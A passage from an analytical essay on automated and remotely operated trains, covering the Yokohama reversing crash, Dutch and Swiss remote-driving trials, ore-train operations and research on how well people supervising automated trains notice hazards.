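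The accident began with a broken wire. When a train reversed at the terminus, station equipment sent it a new direction. Equipment on the train selected the cab at the new front end and set the motors' direction by putting a voltage on one of two wires. The wire for outbound running had rubbed against a steel edge in an equipment compartment until its insulation wore through and the wire broke. According to the train's recorder, this wire lost its voltage during the previous outbound trip, less than an hour before the accident. The inbound trip back to Shin-Sugita used the other wire and went normally.

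A broken wire need not have caused an accident, but the design made it dangerous in two ways. The motor controllers had a memory, so when no voltage arrived on the outbound wire they kept the previous direction, which was inbound. And the train confirmed its direction to the station by checking the circuit that selected the cab, which was working, instead of the wire to the motors. The records give the rest:

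- At 20:14:41 the station equipment received confirmation that the train was set to run outbound.
- At 20:14:55 it sent the command to depart.
- At 20:14:57 the train began to move inbound.
- At 20:15:05 the train reached 25 km/h and the emergency brake came on.
- At 20:15:06 it was at a standstill.

The buffer stop's designers had allowed for an impact at up to 10 km/h. The train slowed from 25 to 16 km/h before the recorder registered any brake pressure, so much of the slowing came from the collision. Train protection did not intervene earlier because the train was below the permitted speed of 40 km/h, and the Japan Transport Safety Board found that no function could detect this kind of backward running.

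Two controllers were monitoring the line, but no alarm appeared before the train left. They learned of the accident from an emergency brake indication and a passenger's call. They then sensibly stopped all the other trains, but this could not help anyone on the train in the accident.

A driver in the front cab would probably have done better. If the train accelerated steadily, after three seconds it had reached only about 9 km/h and used about 4 m of the roughly 24.5 m of clear track behind it. A driver who felt it roll backwards and braked then would very likely have stopped it in time. Yokohama is therefore good evidence for having an attentive person on board, and it counts against relying on a controller watching displays.

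Defenders of the design view can reply that better designers would have prevented the accident. Japan's transport ministry set up a panel of experts and operators, which found that on the other operators' unattended lines, a broken wire of this kind would keep the train from running (MLIT, *「無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会」中間とりまとめ*, interim report, 2019). The Yokohama operator adopted the same principle. The Japan Transport Safety Board thought it likely that the operator, the vehicle manufacturer and the device manufacturer had not clarified the specifications enough with one another or looked hard enough for dangers before the design began.

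This reply is fair, but it relies on hindsight. The other operators had avoided this fault, but that doesn't mean they have avoided the next one. A more general defence would be to measure which way the train moves and stop it if that differs from the commanded direction. Such a check would catch a broken wire, a wiring mistake or a software error without anyone having to list them. But somebody would still have to foresee that a train might run backwards.

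### Lines that nobody can seal

Main lines can't copy the metros completely because they have level crossings and long stretches of open country. Their trains may also have doors in different places, which makes platform doors awkward. Foreste and colleagues found that automated main-line trains will depend on existing safeguards designed for manually driven trains, so they had to assess how well each safeguard would work under automation.

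Speed makes the problem worse. A train's braking distance $d$ depends on its speed $v$ and its rate of deceleration $a$:

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With an assumed deceleration of 0.7 m/s², a train needs about 200 m to stop from 60 km/h and about 1,400 m from 160 km/h. If a sensor detects a lorry at 500 m, the slower train can stop in time, but the faster one will hit the lorry.

Drivers can also have very little time to react, as a level-crossing accident on another line in Yokohama shows. On 5 September 2019 an eight-car Keikyu express hit a lorry, killing the lorry driver and injuring 77 people on the train. A flashing signal had warned the train driver, but according to Jiji Press' *非常ブレーキ「1.8秒以内」 現場前の信号、反応「困難」* (2021), investigators calculated that the driver had to apply the emergency brake within 1.8 seconds of the signal becoming visible. The driver braked after about four seconds,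 and with the weaker service brake. Poles may have hidden some of the flashes, and the company's rules required only that drivers stop promptly. The company has since changed its rules on where to place these signals and now tells drivers to normally use the emergency brake.

A supporter of the design view would connect the warning directly to the brakes, so that nobody had to see the signal. Canadian investigators have also called for automatic protection. But this works only for hazards that designers have foreseen, at places they can equip, and a tree can fall anywhere. Designers can keep a train slow enough to stop within the range of its sensors, and the German and Czech test trains did run slowly, but few intercity passengers would accept such speeds. On a fast open line, then, the equipment may detect a tree too late to stop, though a driver would often see it too late as well.

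### When a stopped train is in danger

Stopping is a good response to an unknown problem only if the train is safe once it has stopped. One of Suzuki's six hazards is that, in an emergency, the train fails to stop where passengers can get out safely. A burning train, for example, must not stop in a tunnel or on a bridge. When somebody started a fire on a Tokaido Shinkansen train in 2015, the driver chose to stop where evacuation would be easier. A system that braked whenever it detected smoke could have stopped the train anywhere.

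After an hour on a stopped train without power or air conditioning, some passengers may also force the doors and climb down to the track, where a live rail or a train on the next line could kill them. Controllers then have to cut the power and stop other trains, which strands their passengers too.

Designers can write exceptions to stopping, such as a rule that a train with a fire on board continues to the next station. But each exception requires a designer to have foreseen the situation, and a major advantage of stopping was that it required no such foresight. The exception could also be wrong in a particular case, for instance if the fire is at the station.

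Having a driver on board isn't always enough. In another of Suzuki's imagined scenarios, somebody attacks passengers on a moving train, and the driver decides to stop at the next station, which is not a scheduled stop. The driver leaves automatic operation on, since the train has to get there anyway. The train passes through the station at speed before the control centre can set up the stop, and the passengers have to wait for another station. Suzuki suggests a button in the cab that asks the control centre for an emergency station stop and switches automatic operation off. The driver would still decide where to stop, but automatic operation would no longer carry the train through the station before the stop was set up.

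On a train with no driver, the decision has to come from a rule or from someone elsewhere. That person would need to know what is happening on board and be able to talk to the passengers. Foreste and colleagues list emergency handling and safety communication with passengers among the points that still needed clarifying, especially for fully automated trains.

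## The case for a remote operator, and how far trials support it

When a train with nobody on board stops between stations, somebody has to find out what is wrong and decide what to do. The railway could send someone, but that takes time, and the stopped train may be blocking the line. A remote operator could instead look through the train's cameras and, if the train is fit to move, drive it to the next station over a data link.

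Funke, Haber and colleagues (2026) make this case in detail in *Migration scenarios for Remote Driving*. They work for Deutsche Bahn, Siemens, the Dutch passenger railway NS and the Dutch track manager ProRail, so their employers include likely buyers of the technology and a likely seller. They expect driverless trains to meet conditions that the automation can't handle, such as failing sensors, trouble with the track or an emergency on the train. For an empty passenger train, the remote operator might only have to drive it to the nearest station or depot, where local staff could take over. A freight train would also have to clear the main line.

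Remote operation could also help with staffing. Drivers who move empty trains between yards and platforms spend much of their shift walking and waiting, and many are close to retirement. A remote operator could move a train in one town and, a few minutes later, another 100 km away. Brandenburger's early results on operators' fatigue also support remote operation.

How many trains one person can look after depends on the job. When *monitoring*, the operator watches trains that drive themselves and may be able to brake them or sound the horn. When *advising*, the operator answers a question, such as what colour a signal is, and the automation acts on the answer. When *driving*, the operator works the power and brakes directly. Funke and colleagues expect one supervisor to monitor several trains, but they assign a separate remote driver to each train that needs driving. One person might therefore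 be able to monitor ten trains but drive only one at a time.

### From the lens to the brake

The train builder CAF supplied a remote-driving system that NS tested on a busy main line. Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026), in *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling*, describe how it works:

1. Four cameras at each end of the train film the track through a wide lens and a zoom lens, the coupler, and the pantograph that collects the current.
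2. Equipment on the train compresses the video and sends it over the public mobile network, through an encrypted connection, along with the speed, brake pressures and fault warnings.
3. A desk in Utrecht, about 116 km from the test line, shows all this to the remote driver. Its levers and buttons resemble those in the cab.
4. When the driver moves a lever, the command travels back over the link and the train's control computer carries it out.
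5. Train protection stays active on board and can brake the train whatever the remote driver does.

The picture usually reached the screen 150 to 200 milliseconds after the camera captured it, but the delay occasionally rose to 1.2 seconds when the network was busy. The engineers measured the delay by filming an atomic clock's time on the train and comparing it with that clock's time in Utrecht. At 125 km/h, a train covers about 7 m in 200 milliseconds and about 42 m in 1.2 seconds. Sending the command back to the train adds a little more delay.

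Drivers can learn to allow for a steady delay more easily than for a varying one. In *Analyses of all data collected during the tests*, Albers, Braakman and de Ruiter (2026) compared the Dutch trial with a Swiss one and reported that fluctuations in the delay caused more difficulty than a longer delay did.

If the link fails, the train has to brake automatically. After two seconds without contact, the Dutch train cancelled the remote driver's commands and applied full service braking until it stopped. At 125 km/h, it would travel 69 m in those two seconds before braking began. The remote driver could resume control once the link returned and the lever was in neutral.

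Stopping when the link fails is sensible, but it limits the use of remote driving to rescue trains. A train that loses its link on a bridge or in a tunnel stops there, and the remote operator can't move it to a better place. In Enschede, a music festival with 17,500 visitors congested the mobile network, and the test train repeatedly lost contact at the same spot. Albers and colleagues report that crowded double-deck trains passing nearby also affected the network. Several hundred stranded passengers all phoning home could therefore make their own rescue harder. Braakman and colleagues suggest investigating reserved network capacity, which would help with congestion but not with a broken transmitter.

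### 750 km with a safety driver

Between June and September 2025, remote drivers made 92 runs with the NS train and covered about 750 km. Most runs were on the 8 km of open line between Hengelo and Enschede, at up to 125 km/h and among ordinary passenger and freight traffic. The test train carried no passengers. A safety driver on board could override the desk at any time, and so could a test supervisor, whom Europe's Rail (2026) counts as a second test driver. The weather was mostly dry, and most runs took place by day.

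The remote drivers were all qualified train drivers, but none had driven remotely before. They got three training runs each and quickly learned to accelerate, brake and follow signals, but found it harder to stop precisely. The average stopping error at Kennispark station was only 0.3 m, but some trains stopped more than 20 m from the mark. Stops short of the mark counted as positive and overruns as negative, so large errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

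In the most serious event, a driver mistook a red signal for yellow. He had already completed several runs, and the test leader had just complimented him on his progress. After Kennispark he came to a yellow signal, which was very unusual on that route. He braked a little, as the train protection required, but later said he had not consciously registered the colour. At the next signal he hesitated between yellow and red, then announced yellow to the crew. By the time he realised it was red, the safety driver was already braking, and the train stopped at a safe distance.

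The driver blamed overconfidence after the compliment. The researchers also mention tiredness, his expectations of the route, his inexperience with the system and the poor contrast between red and yellow on the screen. Any of these except the screen contrast could also affect a driver in a cab.

The trial's summary reports one safety-related intervention by the safety driver, but the detailed results describe two. In the other case, a remote driver failed to recognise a flashing yellow signal, which means that the track ahead may be occupied and the driver must go slowly enough to stop short of any obstacle. Two interventions in 750 km would be far too many for a passenger service. But the remote drivers were beginners using a prototype, and the trial was too small to show how often experienced ones would make such mistakes.

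### A metal wedge on the rail

The Swiss trial tested more directly whether remote operators notice hazards. In February and March 2024, Swiss Federal Railways had 24 of its drivers control a locomotive in the Zurich-Mülligen yard from a desk about 5 km away. The locomotive pulled no wagons and ran at up to 30 km/h. A test driver and a supervisor rode in its cab. Rappo, Wyss and Napoli (2026), in *Results of remotely controlled shunting*, report how the drivers did in twelve situations, some of which involved an obstacle that staff had put on the track.

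The remote drivers completed most of the tasks. Their success rates were between 91 and 97% on several, including coupling to another vehicle, stopping at a buffer and running with no incident. But when staff put a drag shoe on the rail, the drivers stopped for it in only about a quarter of cases. A drag shoe is a metal wedge that yard workers use to hold or stop wagons, much like the brake shoe in Müller and Schmidt's example. Drivers who did both a day and a night session stopped for the drag shoe in 25% of cases by day and 17% at night, even though the night session always came second, when they had more practice.

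Some drivers who did see the drag shoe saw it late, in one case at about 9 m. At the deceleration of 0.7 m/s² assumed earlier, a train needs about 50 m to stop from 30 km/h. The half-second delay typical in this trial adds another 4 m.

This is the most worrying result of the trials, because it limits the chance of a rescue to about a quarter, however good the operator's judgement is. But it applies to a small object seen through cameras that Rappo and colleagues consider inadequate for commercial use, and better cameras might improve it a lot. Larger objects were easier to see. Drivers detected the "person" from as far as 192 m, but this was a high-visibility vest draped over a stop sign, and somebody in a dark coat would be harder to spot.

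Remote drivers also had trouble working out where their vehicle was. In one task they took over a locomotive in front of a set of points, with the relevant signal behind it, and established its exact position in only two-thirds of cases. Calling the controller doesn't always help, because if the driver names the wrong track and another vehicle is standing on it, the controller's display will show that track as occupied and the controller may confirm the wrong location.

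### What the desk leaves out

In both trials, remote drivers could not feel the train accelerate or hear the brakes release, as a driver in a cab can. Several Dutch drivers accidentally reached 132 km/h where the limit was 125, and said they had misjudged their speed because they could not feel the acceleration. To address the same problem, the Swiss team put a digital speedometer in the middle of the main screen, accurate to a tenth of a kilometre per hour.

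The Dutch designers left out sound because they expected video to be enough, and Braakman and colleagues later recommended reconsidering that decision. The Swiss system transmitted cab noise at first, but a warning light on the locomotive interfered with the microphones, so the team switched the sound off. Smell was missing too. Nobody measured how much either loss matters, though a driver who can't hear a bang or smell burning has fewer ways to notice a problem that no sensor was fitted to detect.

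The picture also gave drivers a poorer sense of depth and a narrower view. Dutch drivers found it hard to judge the distance to buffers and signals, and the sign marking where to stop could disappear from the picture as they approached it. They compensated by relying more on their knowledge of the route, which would be less help to an operator who has to rescue a train on an unfamiliar line. Swiss drivers missed having side windows and being able to walk across the cab to check a signal.

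The cameras could also make signals look wrong. On the Swiss screens, a main signal at stop sometimes appeared white instead of red. Some Dutch signals seemed to flicker, which matters because a flashing light there has a different meaning from a steady one.

Working at the desk could also be uncomfortable. Braakman and colleagues describe the answers of seven Dutch drivers. Two reported minor complaints across eight to ten symptoms, suggesting mild motion sickness, and three reported some discomfort that may have had other causes. Three drivers found that processing information took more effort than usual, and this did not ease during the day. The runs lasted about ten minutes, and the trial did not examine alertness over a longer shift.

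Albers and colleagues say that neither trial measured how the same tasks went from a cab, so the results don't compare remote with on-board driving. The Swiss staff on the locomotive did step in when a remote driver missed the drag shoe, but they were supervising a planned test and presumably knew where the shoe was. A driver on board who didn't know might sometimes have missed it too.

In one small direct comparison, the Dutch team asked a remote driver and the safety driver to call out each signal as soon as they were sure of it, without hearing each other. The safety driver was sure earlier, but the team doesn't give distances or the number of signals, so the size of the difference is unknown. The result still casts some doubt on the claim on CAF's *remote train operation* page that its video allows an experience similar to local driving.

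*Train driving by tablet* (2025) describes another way to study the loss of a direct view. Railway staff first drove a train with a tablet from the cab, where they could see the track, and then from the passenger area, where they couldn't. Everyone drove in that order, so practice could hide some of the harm from losing the view. A future trial could have half the drivers start in the passenger area.

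### When the remote driver supervises automation

NS and CAF also combined remote driving with GoA2, so that the train drove itself while the remote driver watched from Utrecht. *Results of remotely monitored stabling and bringing a train to the station* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first field trial to combine the two technologies. The trial used the same line and train, again without passengers and with a safety driver on board. Only two remote drivers took part, both experienced with the systems, and the runs took place in daylight and good weather.

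The automation had no direct data on the state of some signals, so a neural network had to read them from camera images. When a reading was uncertain, the remote driver had to confirm it or correct it on a keypad. This is advising in the sense used above, and it generally failed at full speed. On average, the system could read a signal reliably only when the train was within 30 to 40 m of it. At 125 km/h, that left the remote driver about one second to check the reading against the video and correct it if it was wrong. To correct it, the driver had to enter the colour, any number shown and whether either was flashing, and then confirm the entry.

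The remote drivers could do this when the train was slower or the system read the signal sooner. The limit was therefore the train's camera rather than the drivers' judgement, and better sensors might solve the problem. But the trial illustrates how designers can make an operator formally responsible for a decision without allowing enough time to make it.

Monitoring worked better. Both remote drivers could always take over by braking, and one of them, more than 100 km away, did so when the automation had not begun to brake for a red signal. The driver didn't wait to see whether it would brake later, so the intervention may not have been necessary, but it was still the right decision. The two drivers were less willing to rely on themselves when the automation ran close to the speed limit or the rails might be slippery, because the delay would leave them less time to correct the automation.

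One of the two participants also admitted to being more easily distracted than when driving remotely by hand, because there was less to do. Research on vigilance gives reason to take that seriously, despite the small sample.

### Still somebody on board

| Trial | Track and top speed | Passengers | Safety staff on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss remote shunting | Yard, 30 km/h | None | Test driver and supervisor |
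| Dutch remote driving | Open line and yards, 125 km/h | None | Safety driver and test supervisor |
| Dutch remote driving with GoA2 | Open line and yards, 125 km/h | None | Safety driver and test supervisor |

NS and CAF made a few more runs to and from a depot at Groningen. According to Railway Gazette, two were under remote control and included coupling and uncoupling, and one was at GoA4. None of the trials in the table tested a remote operator who was solely responsible for a train, let alone for its passengers.

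Funke and colleagues acknowledge that a remote driver plus a driver on board costs more than one driver, so the Dutch arrangement saves no money until the driver on board can leave. Before that can happen, the remote driver's desk needs a safe voice connection, among other things. In the Dutch trial, controllers' calls went to the train's own radio, where the safety driver could answer them. Funke and colleagues insist that a controller's call must always reach somebody able to act, and that on passenger trains the remote driver must be able to talk to the passengers. They would introduce remote driving on passenger trains in service last, after depots, empty trains and freight.

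The trials also avoided most of the situations that would justify having a remote operator. Both Dutch studies deliberately excluded equipment failures, track faults and emergencies, and tested only normal operation, which the researchers call the "happy flow". That is a reasonable way to start with a prototype, but the results are much better evidence about moving empty trains on a normal day than about rescuing a train in trouble.

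During an uncoupling test, the coupling jammed and the safety driver had to fix it by hand. Dirt could also build up on cameras that the wipers don't reach, and a remote operator can't get out and clean them. These problems show that a remote operator can replace only part of what a person on the spot does, and that a railway would have to keep staff nearby. Those staff could do such jobs without riding on every train, so the problems don't prove that each train needs a driver.

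### Ore trains in Western Australia

Mining railways have gone further than these trials. Rio Tinto has run ore trains without drivers in the Pilbara region of Western Australia since 2018, monitored by staff in Perth, roughly 1,500 km away. This is good evidence that long, heavy trains can run without a crew under distant supervision. But the trains carry no passengers and cross thinly populated country on the company's own railway. A stop costs the company money, but staff don't have to manage a thousand people who want to get off, as they might with a commuter train.

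Controllers in Perth stopped a runaway ore train on BHP's railway in the same region on 5 November 2018. The train had a driver, who climbed down to secure it with handbrakes after it stopped with 268 loaded wagons because of a fault in its electronic brake system. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the system released the brakes after about an hour, as designed, and that workers sent to help had begun applying handbrakes to the wrong train. The ore train rolled away with nobody on board and ran for about 90 km before the controllers deliberately derailed it by routing it over a set of points. Nobody was hurt.

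The controllers made a good decision in a rare situation. They also had advantages that a passenger railway would rarely offer, including most of an hour to act and empty country in which to wreck the train. They could move the points but could not stop the train. A remote-driving desk would not necessarily have let them stop it, because a brake command works only if the brakes still respond.

### Ten trains and one operator

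The economic appeal of remote operators depends on sharing them. Suppose that one operator looks after ten trains, and that each needs help once in 50 hours of running, for 15 minutes at a time. These figures are invented. The share of time for which the operator is busy is

$$10 \times \frac{1}{50} \times 0.25 = 0.05$$

or 5%. If the trains run into trouble independently, about one call in twenty will come while the operator is already helping another train. A manager who looked at this figure might well give the operator more trains.

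Now suppose that one fault, such as a power failure or a bad software update, stops six of the trains together. The operator can drive only one at a time, so the trains wait 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 minutes. The average wait is 37.5 minutes:

$$\frac{0 + 15 + 30 + 45 + 60 + 75}{6} = 37.5$$

If six trains stop, the last one waits more than an hour, and after an hour passengers on a hot, dark train may start to force the doors. Six is a plausible number because an incident at Urda in Spain halted that many trains.

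A manager can learn very little about this situation from the average workload. Two operators would cut the longest wait to 30 minutes and the average wait to 15. The railway would need six to avoid any wait, and each would be busy for less than 1% of the time on average. It could instead train controllers or station staff to help at the desks when needed, but they are likely to be busy during the same failure. And if the fault is in the data link, extra operators can't reach the trains either.

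Driverless taxis have already sent remote staff more requests than they could answer promptly. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests came in a burst that created a backlog. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. These staff were only giving advice, which should take much less time than driving a train to the next station. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This reduces requests for help instead of relying on enough staff being free to answer them.

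## Whether a person watching an automated train notices a hazard in time

An operator can save a train from an obstacle only by noticing it while the train still has room to stop. This applies to a remote operator at a desk as much as to a driver in the cab. The braking distances given earlier leave out the distance that the train covers before anybody applies the brake. If $v$ is the speed, $t$ the reaction time and $a$ the deceleration, the full stopping distance is

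$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The table assumes a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and the same deceleration as before, 0.7 m/s².

| Speed | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 28 m | 88 m | 116 m |
| 100 km/h | 70 m | 550 m | 620 m |
| 160 km/h | 110 m | 1,410 m | 1,520 m |

At 160 km/h, reacting instantly would shorten the stopping distance by only 110 m. Curves, bridges, trees and darkness often prevent the driver from seeing as far ahead as the train needs to stop, so a driver on a fast line often can't stop for an obstacle, however alert they are. Trains can run at such speeds because signals and train protection keep other trains out of the way, but nothing gives the same assurance about trees and lorries.

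The alternative is on-sight running, which means driving slowly enough to stop within the stretch of track the driver can see is clear. In Germany, drivers running on sight may go no faster than 40 km/h, and must go slower if they can't see far enough. By the formula above, a driver who can see only 50 m around a curve has to slow to about 24 km/h. A journey that takes an hour at 160 km/h would take four hours at 40 km/h, so railways use on-sight running only when the signals can't guarantee a clear track.

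### How quickly drivers react to an object

Cogan, Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation*, measured how long train drivers take to react to an object that appears 800 m ahead. They tested 43 drivers, 18 at the Technical University of Berlin and 25 at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The drivers drove simulated trains by hand and sounded the horn whenever they saw an orange or brown cube. The cubes were 90 or 180 cm tall, roughly the heights of a child and an adult, and the orange ones stood out about twice as strongly from the background.

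The cubes' apparent size affected reaction time most. Drivers took about four times as long to react to the cubes that looked smallest as to those that looked largest, while low contrast added only about 25%. Drivers also took more than twice as long to react at 40 km/h as at 100 km/h, perhaps because an object ahead seems to grow more quickly at higher speeds.

The slow reactions at low speed would do little harm. The last column below combines the average reaction times with a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², assuming that the driver brakes when the drivers in the study sounded the horn.

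| Speed | Cube | Average reaction | What would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | Small, brown | 15.7 s | Stops about 540 m short |
| 100 km/h | Small, brown | 7.8 s | Stops about 30 m short |
| 160 km/h | Small, brown | 4.8 s | Hits it at about 122 km/h |
| 160 km/h | Large, orange | 1.1 s | Hits it at about 110 km/h |

At 160 km/h, even the quickest average reaction doesn't prevent the collision, although slowing to 110 km/h before impact more than halves its energy. At 40 km/h the driver has time to spare. Attention matters most between these speeds. At 100 km/h the driver has about nine seconds to react, so a driver who looks away for ten seconds will hit an object that an attentive driver would have stopped for.

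These times are probably shorter than they would be on a real train. The drivers knew that cubes would appear, the track was straight, and they didn't have to decide whether a cube was dangerous. Real objects would also look smaller than some of the cubes did. At 800 m, something 180 cm tall spans about 7.7 arcminutes of a person's view, but the larger cube in the DLR simulator spanned 13.4, and all the fastest averages come from that cube. But the drivers also knew that nobody would get hurt, so they may have looked less urgently.

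Average reaction times also do not show the slow reactions that cause accidents. *Train Driver Visual Performance*, by Cogan and Milius, estimates the chance that a driver has not yet reacted after a given time, which is closer to what a safety engineer needs. Its 18 drivers appear to be the Berlin group from the larger study, so its similar results do not independently confirm that study's findings.

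This is how alert drivers perform when they drive by hand and expect something to happen. A person supervising an automated train has less to do and little reason to expect anything.

### Why people stop noticing

*Effects of Supervisory Train Control Technology on Operator Attention* (Marinakos, Sheridan and Multer, 2005) traces research on how well people detect rare signals to the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed submarines. In Mackworth's laboratory version of the job, a pointer moved around a blank clock face in small steps and occasionally took a double step. Volunteers watched it for up to two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double step. After about half an hour, they missed more of the double steps. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals over time the vigilance decrement.

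Researchers still disagree about why people become less alert when watching a monotonous scene. One explanation is that the brain needs a certain amount of stimulation to stay alert, and such a scene doesn't provide it. *Identifying the characteristics of driving a GoA2.5 train* (Akatsuka, 2022) applies this idea to railways. Someone driving by hand plans how to reach the next station on time, works the controls, sees the result and adjusts the plan. When equipment takes over the driving, this cycle stops, and the person has only the view ahead to watch, where usually nothing happens.

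Others think that watching is tiring because it takes effort to keep paying attention, so a supervisor who looks idle may be working quite hard. The two accounts could both be true, since a supervisor could be bored at first and then struggle to stay attentive.

Having too little to do may also make people worse at noticing things away from the centre of their view, according to earlier research cited by Cogan and colleagues. That would be a particular problem with hazards that start beside the track, such as a child walking towards it.

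A person watching a gauge may miss a fault because they can't tell it from an ordinary flicker, or because they expect no fault and dismiss what they see. Researchers can use signal detection theory to distinguish these causes by counting false alarms as well as misses. Misses and false alarms can both increase when an observer's eyesight or concentration is failing, but when the observer has only become more reluctant to report faults, misses increase and false alarms fall.

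Marinakos and colleagues observed the second pattern in a train simulator. Over three successive 15-minute periods, participants noticed 22, 20 and 19 of 27 equipment faults and raised 5, 6 and 0 false alarms. They could still tell a fault from normal running about as well as before, but they had become less willing to report one. This is a reasonable adjustment when faults are rare, and they are much rarer on a real railway than in any experiment.

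Laboratory results on vigilance are hard to apply to trains. In most experiments, one signal a minute counts as infrequent, while a driver may go months without seeing an obstacle. Driving a train is also more varied than watching a clock face in a laboratory. A metro driver has doors to close every couple of minutes, but a driver on a long high-speed run may have almost nothing to do for an hour.

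### Automated driving in the simulator

If low workload harms attention, people should notice less when a train drives itself. Spring, McIntosh and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Level of automation effects on train driver vigilance* by having a signal fail either in the first ten minutes of driving or after more than an hour. As Akatsuka explains, they measured vigilance by how far from the danger each participant applied the emergency brake. Participants whose train drove itself did worst. They were also the only group whose performance tended to decline over time, though this was not a firm result. Participants with modest automation, whose signals appeared on a screen in the cab, tended to do slightly better than those with no aids.

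The experiment by Marinakos and colleagues had more mixed results. Twelve people, mostly students, each made three 45-minute trips: one driving by hand, one with a cruise control that held the speed they set, and one with full automation. They had to spot faults on the instruments and stop for cars stuck on level crossings.

| | By hand | Cruise control | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults noticed, out of 27 | 21 | 18 | 22 |
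| False alarms | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Participants noticed at least as many faults with full automation as when they drove by hand. The differences were too small to be statistically significant, but there was no sign that automation made people miss faults. Participants who didn't have to control the speed had more time to look at the other instruments, and both kinds of automation improved their awareness of the motors and bearings.

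Participants did worse with the stuck cars, stopping closer to them with either kind of automation than when they drove by hand. Marinakos and colleagues think that participants may have seen the car just as early but then had to check their speed before deciding how hard to brake. If so, full automation slowed only the steps after noticing the car, and a test that just asked people to press a button would not measure that delay.

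This evidence is weak, however. The difference in stopping distance is statistically significant only with a one-sided test, which can detect harm from automation but not benefit. The participants also earned cash bonuses for catching problems, which professional drivers do not get.

The DLR researchers have worked more with professional drivers. In *Automation in Railway Operations*, Brandenburger, Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues asked 29 of them to rate their workload from 0 to 200, where 100 was the level they considered ideal. The average rating was 96 for driving by hand with Germany's older train protection. With ETCS and its in-cab screen, it was 75 for driving by hand and 66 for automatic driving.

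Drivers felt that they had too little to do when the train drove itself, but they felt much the same when they drove by hand under ETCS. The difference between 75 and 66 wasn't statistically significant. The larger drop came with ETCS, though the track had also changed from a rural line to a high-speed one. Brandenburger and colleagues didn't measure the drivers' performance, so a low rating doesn't show that a driver would have missed anything. They suspect that the novelty of automatic driving kept the drivers interested, and that the effect would be larger once it wore off.

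They gave the same questionnaire to 13 signallers, who set routes for trains as many controllers do. Their average score fell from 103 to 82 when equipment set the routes for them. Automation can also give control-centre staff more to do. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) describes a Dutch simulation in which controllers' workload rose because information from the automated trains didn't fit the traffic management system. The same report predicts more boredom and fatigue among drivers at GoA2, based on an analysis of how their tasks would change in Sweden.

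In *Countering train driver fatigue in automatic train operation*, another DLR team, Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann (2017), directly measured fatigue in 26 drivers who spent two hours in a simulator, in manual and automated modes. Fatigue rose significantly, but people also get tired driving by hand, so the rise alone is not evidence against automation.

Naumann and Brandenburger, in *From GoA2 to Remote Operation*, conclude from the DLR experiments that GoA2 has unfavourable effects on workload, fatigue and performance. They see this as another reason to prefer the remote role that Brandenburger proposes. Hunter and McDermid (2022), in *Investigating Human Error Within GoA-2 Metro Lines*, report from the same research that drivers' take-over times rose more steeply over a session at GoA2 than in manual driving. They also criticise such trials for sometimes pushing drivers to the limit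 for a short time instead of tracking the effects of mild daily monotony over months.

Another DLR experiment, reported in Bosch, Hoyer and colleagues' *Multi-Sensor Vigilance Detection in Train Drivers*, was designed to find physical signs that a driver is losing vigilance. Fourteen professional drivers each supervised three fully automated drives. During the drives, they only had to respond to reminders from the dead man's handle, a device that checks whether the driver is responsive, and sound the horn when they saw an object. They also did a 55-minute memory task, meant to tire them, between the first and third drives.

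By the third drive, the drivers missed more reminders, reacted more slowly and felt sleepier, but with 14 people none of these differences was statistically significant. Only heart-rate variability (how much the time between heartbeats varies) changed significantly. Bosch and colleagues had predicted that fatigue would raise it, but it fell. This contradicts their statement that all the changes went in the expected direction. The experiment also had no manual drives for comparison and used a separate task to tire people, so it can't show that watching an automated train made the drivers less vigilant.

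Simulator tests are unlikely to settle soon whether a person watching an automated train would notice a hazard in time. In a realistic test, a driver would watch the train for hours, with no hint that anything would happen, and then meet one obstacle. Afterwards the driver would expect another, so each driver could supply only one result. If 10 out of 100 drivers missed the obstacle, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. A railway would need a much more precise figure to rely on drivers as a safeguard.

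### What is left for the person in front

Japan has a grade between GoA2 and GoA3, called GoA2.5, meant mainly for rural lines. The railway company JR Kyushu began regular passenger service at this grade on its Kashii Line in March 2024. The train drives itself, and a member of staff in the front cab, who does not necessarily hold a driver's licence, can make an emergency stop. Rural lines can have level crossings without barriers, or even without a warning signal, so this person may have many hazards to watch for.

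Before that service began, Akatsuka compared this job with an ordinary driver's. The equipment takes over 15 of the 37 driving tasks, including almost all those that involve planning or controlling the train's speed. Watching the track remains part of the job and makes up a larger share of it, although the amount of watching does not increase.

Akatsuka also distinguishes two ways of watching. A person can wait for a danger to appear and then respond, as when a warning light starts to flash. Or they can search for things that might become dangerous, such as a car approaching a crossing or somebody standing near the fence, and keep an eye on them. Searching gives extra time to respond, because the person is ready before anything has gone wrong. The drivers interviewed by Müller and Schmidt judged their pictures in a similar way. Searching is also more demanding than waiting when a person is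 half asleep.

This is part of why the cube experiments could be misleading. Their task, pressing a button when an orange cube appears, tests whether people respond to a danger but not whether they are still looking for one. A bored attendant might do well on this task and still fail to think about the car.

Akatsuka's study proposes ten questionnaire items about monotony, such as whether staff soon get tired of the work, but nobody had yet answered them, so the study doesn't measure whether these effects occur. The prediction that monotony can set in within 30 minutes comes from earlier research on other jobs.

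### Missed doors on the London Underground

Hunter and McDermid use RAIB investigations to describe two incidents that show what the loss of attention can look like in service. Several London Underground lines run at GoA2, with a driver who works the doors, checks the platform on monitors and starts the train.

At Notting Hill Gate on 31 January 2018, the closing doors trapped a passenger. The driver didn't notice and started the train, which dragged her about 75 m along the platform and another 15 m into the tunnel. She was seriously injured. Investigators pointed to the driver's low workload and repetitive actions. In such conditions people can start to respond automatically, which makes them quicker but less attentive and more prone to errors.

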